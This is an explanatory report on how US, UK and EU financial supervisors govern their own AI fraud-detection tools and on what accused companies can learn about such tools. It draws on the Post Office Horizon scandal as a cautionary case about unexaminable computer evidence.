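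Counting users can't show whether a tool helps. Suppose a firm runs two tools on the same ledgers. The first flags 10,000 entries, and follow-up work finds 20 misstatements. The second flags 5,000, and follow-up work finds 15. The second tool has higher precision (0.3% against 0.2%) and halves the follow-up work, but it misses at least five misstatements that the first caught. To choose between them, the firm needs to know how serious the missed misstatements were and what else the auditors could do with the time saved. It could also plant errors in copies of old ledgers to estimate what both tools miss.

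KPMG's trial could provide some of this evidence. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that KPMG ran the AI-driven audit alongside a conventional one at a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized UK listed companies. A firm that runs both audits can compare the errors it finds and the questions it asks the company in each. A trial at one company can't show how often the AI would miss a rare fraud, so the firm would have to repeat the comparison many times.

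Regulators may eventually ask for such results. The PCAOB was developing rules to make firms report performance measures, but set them aside after Donald Trump's election. In June 2026 it asked the public whether it should resume that work, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. The IAASB plans to publish in July or August 2027 its guide to monitoring AI tools after their release.

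## What rules and plans govern supervisors' own use of AI

Audit firms have to show an audit regulator how they used their AI tools. Supervisors mostly check their own tools, under rules that governments wrote for public bodies in general. Few of those rules mention company accounts or share trading, so whether they protect Fennick can depend on wording, such as whether a rule refers to an "individual" or an "entity".

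### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies work, issued it in April 2025. It covers independent agencies such as the SEC and, according to a footnote, applies when an agency uses AI to carry out an enforcement action. The PCAOB is outside its scope because Congress set it up as a private non-profit body.

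The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include "an individual or entity's civil rights, civil liberties, or privacy", so effects on a company can count. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

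Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. The list includes detecting fraud against government services and enforcing trade sanctions, which often affects companies, but not detecting fraud in company accounts. It also includes risk assessments "about individuals" in law enforcement. A tool that ranks investors by how likely they are to be insiders might therefore qualify if the SEC's civil investigations count as law enforcement, which the memorandum does not specify.

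The memorandum excludes no system for being too simple, so a formula with weights learned from data, such as the M-score, probably counts as AI. A filter that people wrote entirely by hand, such as one that lists journal entries posted at night, does not count as AI.

An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. The examples in the last column are not from the memorandum.

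| Practice | What the agency must do | Example for a tool that scores accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the tool before use, in a way that reflects real conditions | Use test data in which about 1% of companies are real cases |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, costs and effects on rights, get an independent review inside the agency, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Estimate how many honest companies will receive a letter |
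| Monitoring | Keep testing, and have people review the tool periodically | Check whether precision falls during a recession |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output | Explain that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of fraud |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | Let an analyst close a flag without a manager's approval |
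| Appeal | Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Unclear, because Fennick is not an individual |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ask listed companies about common innocent explanations |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a company can't enforce it directly.

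The phrase "principal basis" has drawn the most criticism. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called it "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies reported 110 uses that they had to presume were high-impact but decided were not, and many cited this phrase as the reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is easier to apply, but it would also cover tools that have little influence on the result.

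A supervisor could make the existing test less subjective by measuring how long its analysts spend on each file and what share of the tool's flags they pass on. If they spend a few minutes and pass on 95 of every 100, the flags in effect determine which companies receive letters. The analysts' own evidence matters much more if they close half the flags after reading the companies' filings. The same software could therefore be high-impact at one agency and not at another.

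### How the SEC applies the memorandum

*OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025), by the SEC's chief AI officer, describes how the agency plans to govern its own use of AI. By September 2025 the SEC had set up a governance group and written a form for each division to report how it uses AI and whether the use is high-impact. The chief AI officer would review the forms, and each division would certify every year that its list of AI uses was complete.

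The SEC had not yet put most of its controls for high-impact AI in place. It planned to develop processes for documenting the minimum practices and for handling waivers. It also planned to evaluate its controls against deploying high-impact AI that breaks the rules, and to review how it would shut such a system down. The plan predates the April 2026 deadline by about six months, so the SEC may have finished this work since.

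The SEC has probably not classed any enforcement tool as high-impact. It reported 28 uses of AI for 2024, and the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* appears to show none in the older category for uses that affect rights or safety. It reported 60 uses for 2025. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tally of OMB data, lists 12 agencies with high-impact systems in 2025, and the SEC is not among them. Those 12 agencies account for 443 of the 445 high-impact systems, so the SEC could have at most two.

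Other agencies classify their tools differently from the SEC. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises savings and loan cooperatives, classed five of its six systems as high-impact. The FBI gave the same label to nine of its 27 law enforcement uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The FBI investigates crimes and can arrest people, so some difference is reasonable.

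For years, the SEC has had tools that rank suspects. Route Fifty's *Where to find AI in federal agencies* (2020) describes ARTEMIS, which searched more than 6 billion trading records for people who repeatedly trade on inside information, and ATLAS, which looked for first-time offenders. A third tool read the forms that investment advisers file each year and marked advisers as high, medium or low priority for further investigation. The SEC could argue that such a ranking is only a starting point, and that investigators base their decisions on what they find afterwards. That is a good argument for fines but a weaker one for opening an inquiry, because at that stage the ranking may be most of what the staff have, and an inquiry is already expensive for the company.

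The public inventory can also be incomplete. The SEC planned to ask its divisions which uses it should withhold, and enforcement tools are obvious candidates. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify many uses of ordinary commercial products on a form instead of describing each one. They must still report high-impact uses of these products individually, so whether a use is reported individually often depends on whether it is classified as high-impact.

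The high-impact label would not guarantee that Fennick could appeal. Of the 445 high-impact systems, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 and one in progress for 78. They called an appeal inapplicable for 34 and gave no answer for 317. AI Analytics points out that systems with no answer may still have safeguards. Agencies filed many of these entries before the April deadline, and some have since updated their own lists.

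### The Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics

In fiscal 2026 the SEC's enforcement division created an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the federal government's current term for AI. *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster. It also expects companies to receive more frequent and more targeted document requests, with shorter deadlines. Basis Desk's *SEC Fiscal 2026 Enforcement Yields $1.1B in Relief* (2026), an AI-written summary of the SEC's announcement, also mentions reviewing transcripts and tracing money, including through blockchains.

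The office is separate from the SEC's economics division, which has its own AI team. In May 2026 that division renamed its data science office the Office of Advanced Analytics and Artificial Intelligence, according to *SEC Renames Three DERA Offices* (2026). An AI task force has also worked across the agency since August 2025. It is responsible for both speeding up adoption and controlling it, with duties the SEC lists as centralising AI work, removing barriers, focusing on the most useful applications and "maintaining governance".

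Targeted requests could help an honest company. In the earlier example, Fennick had to search 300,000 emails, which took 5,000 hours and cost $400,000. If better software let the SEC ask for only the 60,000 most relevant emails, the cost would fall to $80,000. But five such requests would bring the total back to $400,000. Shorter deadlines would also be a problem for a small company, which may struggle to find enough reviewers. Sixteen reviewers working 40 hours a week can get through 5,000 hours of emails in about eight weeks, but a four-week deadline requires twice as many people.

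Staffing will influence how the SEC uses the time that AI saves. Its enforcement division has lost hundreds of employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Software can do some of the document reading they did, but it can't call a distributor to ask whether the mowers were returnable, and the remaining staff may have less time to look for innocent explanations. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* argues that the SEC should invest more in measuring and reducing AI errors before anyone expects results.

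The SEC's enforcement actions have not risen so far. It filed 583 in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. The fall reflects new priorities as well as fewer staff, so it is poor evidence about the AI tools. The law firm WilmerHale warns companies not to assume that the fall means a lower risk of enforcement, because the enforcement division's leaders want staff to open more cases that match their priorities.

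### The FCA's plans for AI agents

The UK has no general AI law, and the FCA's plans for its own AI appear mainly in speeches and reviews. The FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The Mills Review, a study led by the FCA executive Sheldon Mills on AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, went further and called for agentic supervision. In October 2026 Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that specialists would still make the hard judgements.

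Somebody still has to decide which judgements are hard. Suppose the FCA's systems produce 1,000 alerts in a week, and an agent gathers news and trading histories, closes 900 alerts as harmless, and passes 100 to specialists. The agent has then made 900 decisions by itself. Most honest traders would benefit because nobody would bother them, but no specialist would review the alert about an insider whose trades looked routine.

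As with unflagged companies, the FCA could check a random sample of the closed alerts. If specialists reviewed 60 of the 900 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 45 alerts a week.

The FCA has made its principle of human judgement public, but the principle does not specify the practical safeguards. To assess them, an outsider would need to know how often the alerts are wrong, whether an agent can close an alert alone, how long a specialist spends on each case, and whether the FCA tests its specialists with alerts it knows to be wrong. The FCA could conveniently publish the answers through the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe their tools and who oversees them. The answers would not reveal the thresholds that a manipulator would want to know.

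UK data protection law offers firmer safeguards, but only to people. If a public body makes a significant, fully automated decision about someone, that person can generally ask for human intervention and contest it. Fennick could not use these rights, because a company has no personal data, but one of the three investors who bought its shares might be able to, subject to exemptions for crime and regulatory work.

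### Which parts of the EU AI Act reach supervisors

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as businesses, so it covers national supervisors such as Germany's BaFin and Italy's CONSOB. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, which it classifies as high-risk.

The act bans authorities from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. According to Recital 42, an explanatory passage at the start of the act, this does not affect tools that assess the likelihood of "financial fraud by undertakings" (roughly, businesses) from suspicious transactions. Such tools analyse what a business did and do not profile individuals. A supervisor that scores Fennick on its unpaid invoices is therefore well outside the ban, but it would risk breaching it by predicting fraud by Fennick's finance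 director from his nationality and personal debts.

The list of high-risk uses also focuses on individuals. Its law enforcement section includes tools that assess the risk of "a natural person" offending and tools that profile people during criminal investigations. But the entry for tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases isn't limited to individuals, so it could cover a case against a company. The entry for AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law could also cover such a case.

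Even these entries may not cover most supervisors' work, because the law enforcement section concerns crimes and supervisors usually impose administrative penalties. According to Recital 59, tools intended specifically for tax and customs authorities to use in administrative proceedings are not high-risk law enforcement tools. The recital does not mention securities supervisors, but they could argue that the same reasoning applies to them.

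The two flags in Fennick's case could therefore fall under different rules. The score for Fennick's accounts would probably not count as high-risk, but the alert on the three investors might, if the authority investigates insider dealing as a crime and its software builds a profile of each investor. The authority would then have to use a tool with documented accuracy and automatic logs, assign trained people to oversee it, and in most cases assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

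The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for the listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
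| The same duties for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

A supervisor that buys a high-risk tool before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have until 2030 to comply. The alert on the three investors may come from an older system of this kind.

### Should companies have the same protection as people?

The rules differ in how far they leave companies out.

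| Safeguard | Accused person | Accused company |
|---|---|---|
| US practices for high-impact AI | Covered if the use is high-impact | Included in the definition, but the appeal is for "individuals" |
| EU ban on crime prediction | Covered | Not covered |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Covered for several investigative uses | Covered for few uses, such as evaluating evidence in criminal cases |
| UK and EU rules on automated decisions | Covered, with exemptions | Not covered |

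One argument for extending these safeguards to companies is that when an authority wrongly accuses a company, most of the harm falls on people, such as employees who can lose their jobs and owners who can lose their savings. The distinction between people and companies is especially arbitrary for very small businesses. A financial adviser who works under her own name has data protection rights against an automated decision. If she sets up a company and is its only employee, those rights may not cover a decision about the company, although a mistake would hurt her just as much.

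Supervisors would benefit from testing too. A tool that nobody has tested on honest companies wastes analysts' time, and its errors make a supervisor's real cases look less credible. Testing is also inexpensive compared with the harm from a wrongful inquiry. If a yearly test cost $200,000 and a wrongful inquiry cost $500,000, testing would break even by preventing one wrongful inquiry every two and a half years.

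The main counterargument is that companies need less protection than people do. They can't go to prison, and large ones can afford good lawyers. They also have long-standing rights to respond before a supervisor makes a finding and to challenge the finding in court, whether or not software was involved. Much of the law on AI is meant to protect dignity and private life, which companies have only in a limited sense or not at all.

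Extra rights could also help guilty companies. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, the tool flagged 291 companies, of which about 43 had misstated their accounts. If each company had a right to know about its flag, those 43 would learn that the supervisor was watching them and could destroy evidence. Appeals would also be slow. At five hours each, 291 would take 1,455 hours, while the two analysts in that example had 240 hours a month for flags.

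These objections apply strongly to giving every flagged company notice and an appeal. They apply much less to testing, monitoring and publishing error rates, because a supervisor does that work once for each tool and doesn't have to warn anyone. Notice and a right to reply can wait until the supervisor demands something from the company. By then the company knows about the inquiry, and a mistake has begun to do more harm.

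M-25-21 would need only small changes to work this way. OMB could add the selection of companies for investigation to the uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, and replace "individuals" with "individuals and entities" in the section on appeals. That section already includes the words "when appropriate", which would let the SEC keep an early flag secret. Making these changes would be harder in the EU, because its high-risk list is part of the act and adding a use requires a formal procedure.

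### International proposals

International bodies have offered supervisors advice, but none of it is binding. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published a toolkit for financial supervisors that divides an AI project into stages, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished tool. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, the training and research arm for supervisors at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reviewed supervisors' use of generative AI and found that they were starting with basic tasks, such as summarising and searching documents, where staff can check the result against the source.

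This gradual approach makes sense for a supervisor with little experience of AI. An analyst can check a summary of a bank's annual report against the original in an hour and easily correct it, and staff learn what kinds of mistakes the model makes. But this experience is of limited use for tools that score companies, because the supervisor may not learn for years whether a company it cleared had committed fraud.

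Amstad, the chair of Switzerland's FINMA, has called for a human in the loop when supervisors make significant interventions. The rule is simple enough for countries with very different laws to adopt, and it would prevent the worst failure in the Michigan case, in which a computer issued fraud findings on its own. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as significant. A fine or the loss of a licence clearly does. A supervisor may see a letter asking for two years of emails as routine, but it could cost Fennick $400,000.

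A supervisor could define significance by the expected cost to the company. It might let software send a reminder about a late form, require one analyst to approve a question that a company can answer in a day, and require a senior official to approve any demand likely to cost the company more than $50,000. That limit should be lower for small companies, because $50,000 may be a year's profit for a small adviser.

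### Who answers when a vendor's tool is wrong

Supervisors buy many of their tools. Szczepanik writes that contractors typically own the intellectual property in the commercial AI products the SEC uses, so the SEC may not have access to the code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. If such a tool wrongly flags Fennick, the SEC may not be able to find out exactly why.

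The SEC can still measure how often a tool flags honest companies. Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a high-impact tool's code must test it in another way, such as by sending it cases and checking the results. The SEC could run the accounts of 1,000 companies that it has good reason to think honest through the tool. If the tool flagged 50, its false positive rate would be about 5%, and probably between 4% and 6.5%. The agency may also have the vendor run the test cases and report the results, but this is less reliable because the vendor could tune the tool to those cases. Vought recommends checking that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

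Within the US government, the agency remains responsible for a high-impact tool. A named official must sign to accept the risk, and the agency must stop using the tool if it can't meet the minimum practices. The EU divides the duties for high-risk tools between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops the tool or has it developed under its own name, must make sure it is accurate and well documented. The deployer, here the supervisor, must follow the instructions, oversee the tool and keep its logs. A supervisor that builds its own tool has both sets of duties. A supervisor can also take on the provider's duties by substantially changing a tool it bought, or by using an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose.

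Even so, Fennick may not be compensated. The FCA is immune from claims for damages over its official work unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. An independent commissioner can recommend a payment after a complaint, but the FCA doesn't have to follow the recommendation. US law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary choices, including whether to investigate.

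Suing the vendor would also be difficult. Fennick has no contract with it, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone outside the contract. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals, not companies, can claim under them, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. A supervisor might recover money from the vendor under their contract, but Fennick would not receive it.

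The contract also matters to Fennick because it determines what evidence will exist later. Vendors update their models often, and the version that produced a flag in March may be gone when a court asks about it the following year. A supervisor should require the vendor to keep each version, or at least enough records to reproduce its results. It should also secure the right to show those records to a court and, under confidentiality, to the accused company's experts. If the vendor refuses, the supervisor can still use the tool to choose which files to read first, but it should be able to prove its case entirely from other evidence.

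## How an accused company can see, answer and appeal the evidence

Even if a supervisor keeps complete records of the tool that flagged Fennick, Fennick can't ask for them until it knows a tool was used. It usually doesn't know this at the start of a case, because the first letter lists the documents the supervisor wants, and supervisors rarely explain what prompted the request.

Fennick learns slightly more from a formal SEC investigation. Staff need a formal order before they can issue subpoenas, and a company that receives a subpoena can ask to see the order. The order names the rules that someone may have broken, usually in broad terms. The SEC has withdrawn its enforcement director's power to issue these orders, according to Foley's *The SEC Enforcement Division Announces Significant Changes to Its Processes* (2026), so the commissioners now have to approve them. A commissioner could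 then ask whether staff have any evidence against Fennick besides a score.

Fennick can answer before it is charged. If the year-end sales were genuine, it can send the retail chain's contract with its first reply, which may end the case. But a company that hasn't seen the score may not know which of its figures it needs to explain.

### The SEC's Wells process

When SEC staff plan to recommend charges against a company, they normally tell it first and let it respond. This is called the Wells process, after John Wells, whose committee proposed it in 1972. Staff can skip it, for example if a suspect might move money abroad.

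The SEC's enforcement division changed its Wells process on 24 February 2026, in the first material update to its Enforcement Manual since 2017, according to Debevoise's *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026). Staff now telephone first and then send a written notice. The notice must state the charges and the types of relief, such as a fine, that staff expect to recommend, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*.

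The company can then ask to see the evidence. The manual directs staff to "be forthcoming" about the investigative file and to make reasonable efforts to show the company the relevant parts. Staff should also tell the company about "salient probative evidence", as quoted in JD Supra's *The SEC Revises its Enforcement Manual For the First Time Since 2017*. Bradley's *SEC Updates Enforcement Manual, Improving Process and Transparency* (2026) points out that staff can withhold privileged or confidential material and that they decide case by case what to share.

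The company normally has four weeks to send a written reply, called a Wells submission. The usual deadline was previously two weeks, though staff often extended it (Mondaq, *SEC Overhauls Enforcement Manual*). The company can ask in writing for more time, but staff can refuse "for good cause" (JD Supra, *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual*). According to the SEC's manual, an expert report may help in technical cases.

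The company's lawyers can also argue the case in person. The meeting should take place within four weeks of the submission, with an official at associate director level or above. The law firm Milbank (2026) cautions that the manual doesn't entitle the company to a meeting. Foley welcomes the presence of the person who approves both the Wells notice and the recommendation to the commissioners. That person can stop the case, but has already approved the notice. If the case goes ahead, the commissioners vote on whether to bring charges.

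Suppose Fennick receives a notice accusing it of booking sales too early. Its best reply is the contract showing that the retail chain had no right to return the mowers, along with delivery notes and proof of payment. An expert could add that the SEC compared Fennick with manufacturers whose sales are spread evenly over the year, but only if Fennick knows which companies the SEC used.

A reply also carries risks, because the SEC can use it as evidence against the company and shareholders who sue may obtain a copy. A company with incomplete records may therefore say little, even if it is honest. It may also settle. If a trial would cost $3 million and the SEC would accept $1 million, settling is cheaper whether or not the company broke a rule.

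### Warning notices in the UK

The FCA's process gives a company firmer rights because they are set out in an act of Parliament, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. In a contested case, investigators take their evidence to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, a part of the FCA whose members did not work on the investigation. If the committee agrees there is a case, it issues a warning notice stating the proposed penalty and the reasons for it. The company has at least 14 days to respond.

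When the FCA issues the notice, it must normally give the company access to the material it relied on. It must also disclose other material that it thinks might undermine the decision. It can withhold legally privileged documents and, in some circumstances, material whose release would be unfair to others or against the public interest.

If the committee still wants to impose a penalty after reading the response, it issues a decision notice. The company then has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that considers the evidence afresh. The FCA can publish a decision notice while the tribunal case is running, so the publicity may harm a company that later wins.

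### The right of access to the file in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone, including companies, the right to see their file when an EU body is about to decide against them. This right covers the few financial firms that EU bodies supervise directly, such as credit rating agencies and the largest banks. National supervisors, such as BaFin and CONSOB, follow national procedures but must respect the rights of defence when they apply EU law.

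In *UBS Europe* (2018), a case about Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the EU Court of Justice held that an accused person should have access to all documents in the file that may be relevant to the defence, whether they help or harm it. The court made exceptions for other people's business secrets, the authority's internal documents and other confidential information. A supervisor could argue that a risk score is an internal document.

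A 2022 case about software that compares airline passengers' data with risk criteria is a better precedent for a company that wants to see how a tool works. The same court accepted that authorities could keep the exact criteria secret at first, as long as passengers could understand how the program worked well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, both the judge and the passenger had to be able to examine the criteria and the program, except where this would threaten state security. The case was about people and a different EU law, so a company could cite it only by analogy.

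### Whether the company learns about the tool

Nobody designed these procedures with scoring tools in mind. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from their general wording.

| Stage | What the company usually sees | What it can expect to learn about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | A list of questions and documents | Nothing |
| Formal investigation | The general subject and the rules at issue | Nothing |
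| SEC Wells notice | Proposed charges, relief and parts of the file | Whatever staff consider relevant and choose to share |
| FCA warning notice | Reasons, the material relied on and material that might undermine the decision | The score if the committee relied on it, and perhaps known errors |
| EU access to the file | Relevant documents, except internal or confidential ones | Often nothing, if the score counts as internal |
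| Court or tribunal | The full case against it, and any further documents the court orders | Possibly the score, method and error rate |

Supervisors can avoid most of this disclosure by treating the flag as a lead and proving the case with other evidence, which is often reasonable. The SEC's finding against Interface, the carpet manufacturer, rested on draft accounts and written instructions, which would have proved the same thing however the SEC had selected the company. An error rate of 85% among flagged companies would not have helped Interface's defence, because it describes the group as a whole.

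The accused need more information when a supervisor uses the tool's output as proof. For example, a network analysis might be the only evidence of a link between Fennick's finance director and the three investors, or a model might estimate how much profit they made illegally. Fennick and the investors would then need the input data, the version of the software, a list of its known faults and its error rate on similar cases. They would also need a way to rerun the analysis with corrected data.

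Accused companies can get an error rate only if somebody has measured it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Hamwee, who sat on a House of Lords committee that studied new technology in the justice system in 2022, recalled that the committee found plenty of enthusiasm but no matching commitment to thorough evaluation.

### Why supervisors keep their methods secret

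The most common reason for keeping a tool's details secret is to prevent evasion. A company that knows the tool's threshold can adjust its accounts to stay just below it. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold investigative techniques if releasing them could help people get around the law.

This is a good reason to hide the threshold and the weights, but a poor one to hide the error rate, since knowing that the false positive rate is 5% doesn't help anyone disguise a fraud. It is also weaker once a company has been charged, because the accounts in question are already public and the company can't change them unnoticed. A supervisor could let an independent expert examine the tool under a confidentiality order and tell the court whether it had worked properly, without revealing the formula.

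Confidential sources are harder to protect. A flag may combine a score with a tip from an employee, and US law restricts what the SEC can reveal about whistleblowers. If a supervisor always told companies when software had raised the flag, and Fennick's notice did not mention software, Fennick could guess that a person had reported it and start looking for that person. The supervisor could avoid this by running the same tool on every company it charges and disclosing each result without saying what started the case.

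The data may also belong to other companies. Showing Fennick a score that compares it with 40 similar companies could reveal their confidential returns. The supervisor could remove the names and give only averages, but in an industry with three companies Fennick would still recognise its rivals.

### Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system

The UK Post Office's Horizon system is the clearest warning about software that the accused can't examine. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, from the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office introduced it in its branches from 1999.

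Sub-postmasters ran most of these branches as small businesses. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted how much was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt.

Faults in the Horizon software could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller outlet. When the screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Its records then showed that the outlet should have had £24,000 more than it had been sent.

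Many sub-postmasters paid such shortfalls from their savings. To keep trading, others had to sign accounts they knew didn't balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office investigated most of the cases and brought the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Some sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid a theft charge and prison.

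Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, pleaded not guilty to stealing £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data. Days before her trial in October 2010, the Post Office's legal department received a note about a bug that had affected dozens of branches, but her defence did not get it. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

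Lee Castleton's case was civil, which makes it closer to most supervisors' cases. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts more than 900 sub-postmasters convicted between 1999 and 2015, against 90 in the 11 years before, which is more than six times as many a year. A new system might have exposed some real theft, but a jump this large should have made the Post Office test the software before it prosecuted anyone else. The Post Office brought around 700 of the cases, and other authorities, including the UK's benefits department, brought the rest. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's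 *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

The turning point was a lawsuit by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The claimants had needed Fujitsu's internal records of known errors to get this ruling, and the Post Office at first refused to hand them over. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told Parliament that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament).

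The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Appeals were slow, so Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions together through an act that took effect on 24 May 2024. The act left out the benefits department's cases.

A public inquiry has since heard 298 witnesses over 226 days (Hodge Jones & Allen, *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*). In July 2025, the first volume of its report concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults, but instead prosecuted people while maintaining "the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). It also found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of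 the scandal.

The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. Five volumes remain. In July the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that he would publish them together and was still some months from finishing. At the end of November the police said their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

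Fennick keeps its own ledger, contracts and bank statements, so it would be in a better position than a sub-postmaster, whose accounts were inside the disputed system. A company is closest to a sub-postmaster's position when the evidence against it comes from data it never held, such as other traders' orders or a model's comparison with its competitors.

### The presumption that computers work

English courts once required proof that a computer was working properly before admitting its output as evidence in criminal cases. Prosecutors complained that good cases could fail on a technicality, and the Post Office was among those who wanted the rule removed. The Law Gazette reports that Parliament repealed it from 2000 on the Law Commission's recommendation. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence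 generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise.

An accused person can often find such evidence only in the records of whoever runs the computer. Still, the presumption may explain less of the Horizon scandal than people assume. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who followed the cases for years, notes that apparently no one quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. Courts and lawyers may have trusted the computer without relying on a rule. Misra needed to see the note about the bug at least as much as she needed a different presumption.

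The presumption is also badly suited to AI. In the earlier example, 248 of the 291 flagged companies were honest, although the tool worked as its designers intended. A court that presumes the tool was working properly learns almost nothing about whether Fennick did anything wrong. Probable Futures, a group of academics, proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the most for complex probabilistic systems and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. These levels make sense for AI, but Horizon also followed fixed rules, so courts would need to be careful about which systems they give the least scrutiny.

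The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to abolish it. Under her amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister. According to Lord Arbuthnot, the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament).

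The main objection to abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly is that almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, so proving that each computer worked would cause long delays. Arbuthnot replied that courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He took both examples from the minister's letter to him. The amendment would also have exempted unchallenged evidence, which includes most text messages and till receipts.

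Change has been slow since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) recorded members' concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the Lords who had debated the bill. The drafts deal with hearsay and aim to make prosecutors meet existing conditions, such as proving that information typed into a computer was accurate. This may do little about faults like Horizon's, which could produce a false shortfall from correct entries. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay, and the bill did not remove the presumption.

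A full reform of criminal procedure would still not apply to most of the FCA's cases, because the FCA usually seeks civil penalties. Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at the civil rules as well. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could dispute computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Fennick would face that problem whatever the law presumes about computer evidence.

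### Appeals, complaints and immunity

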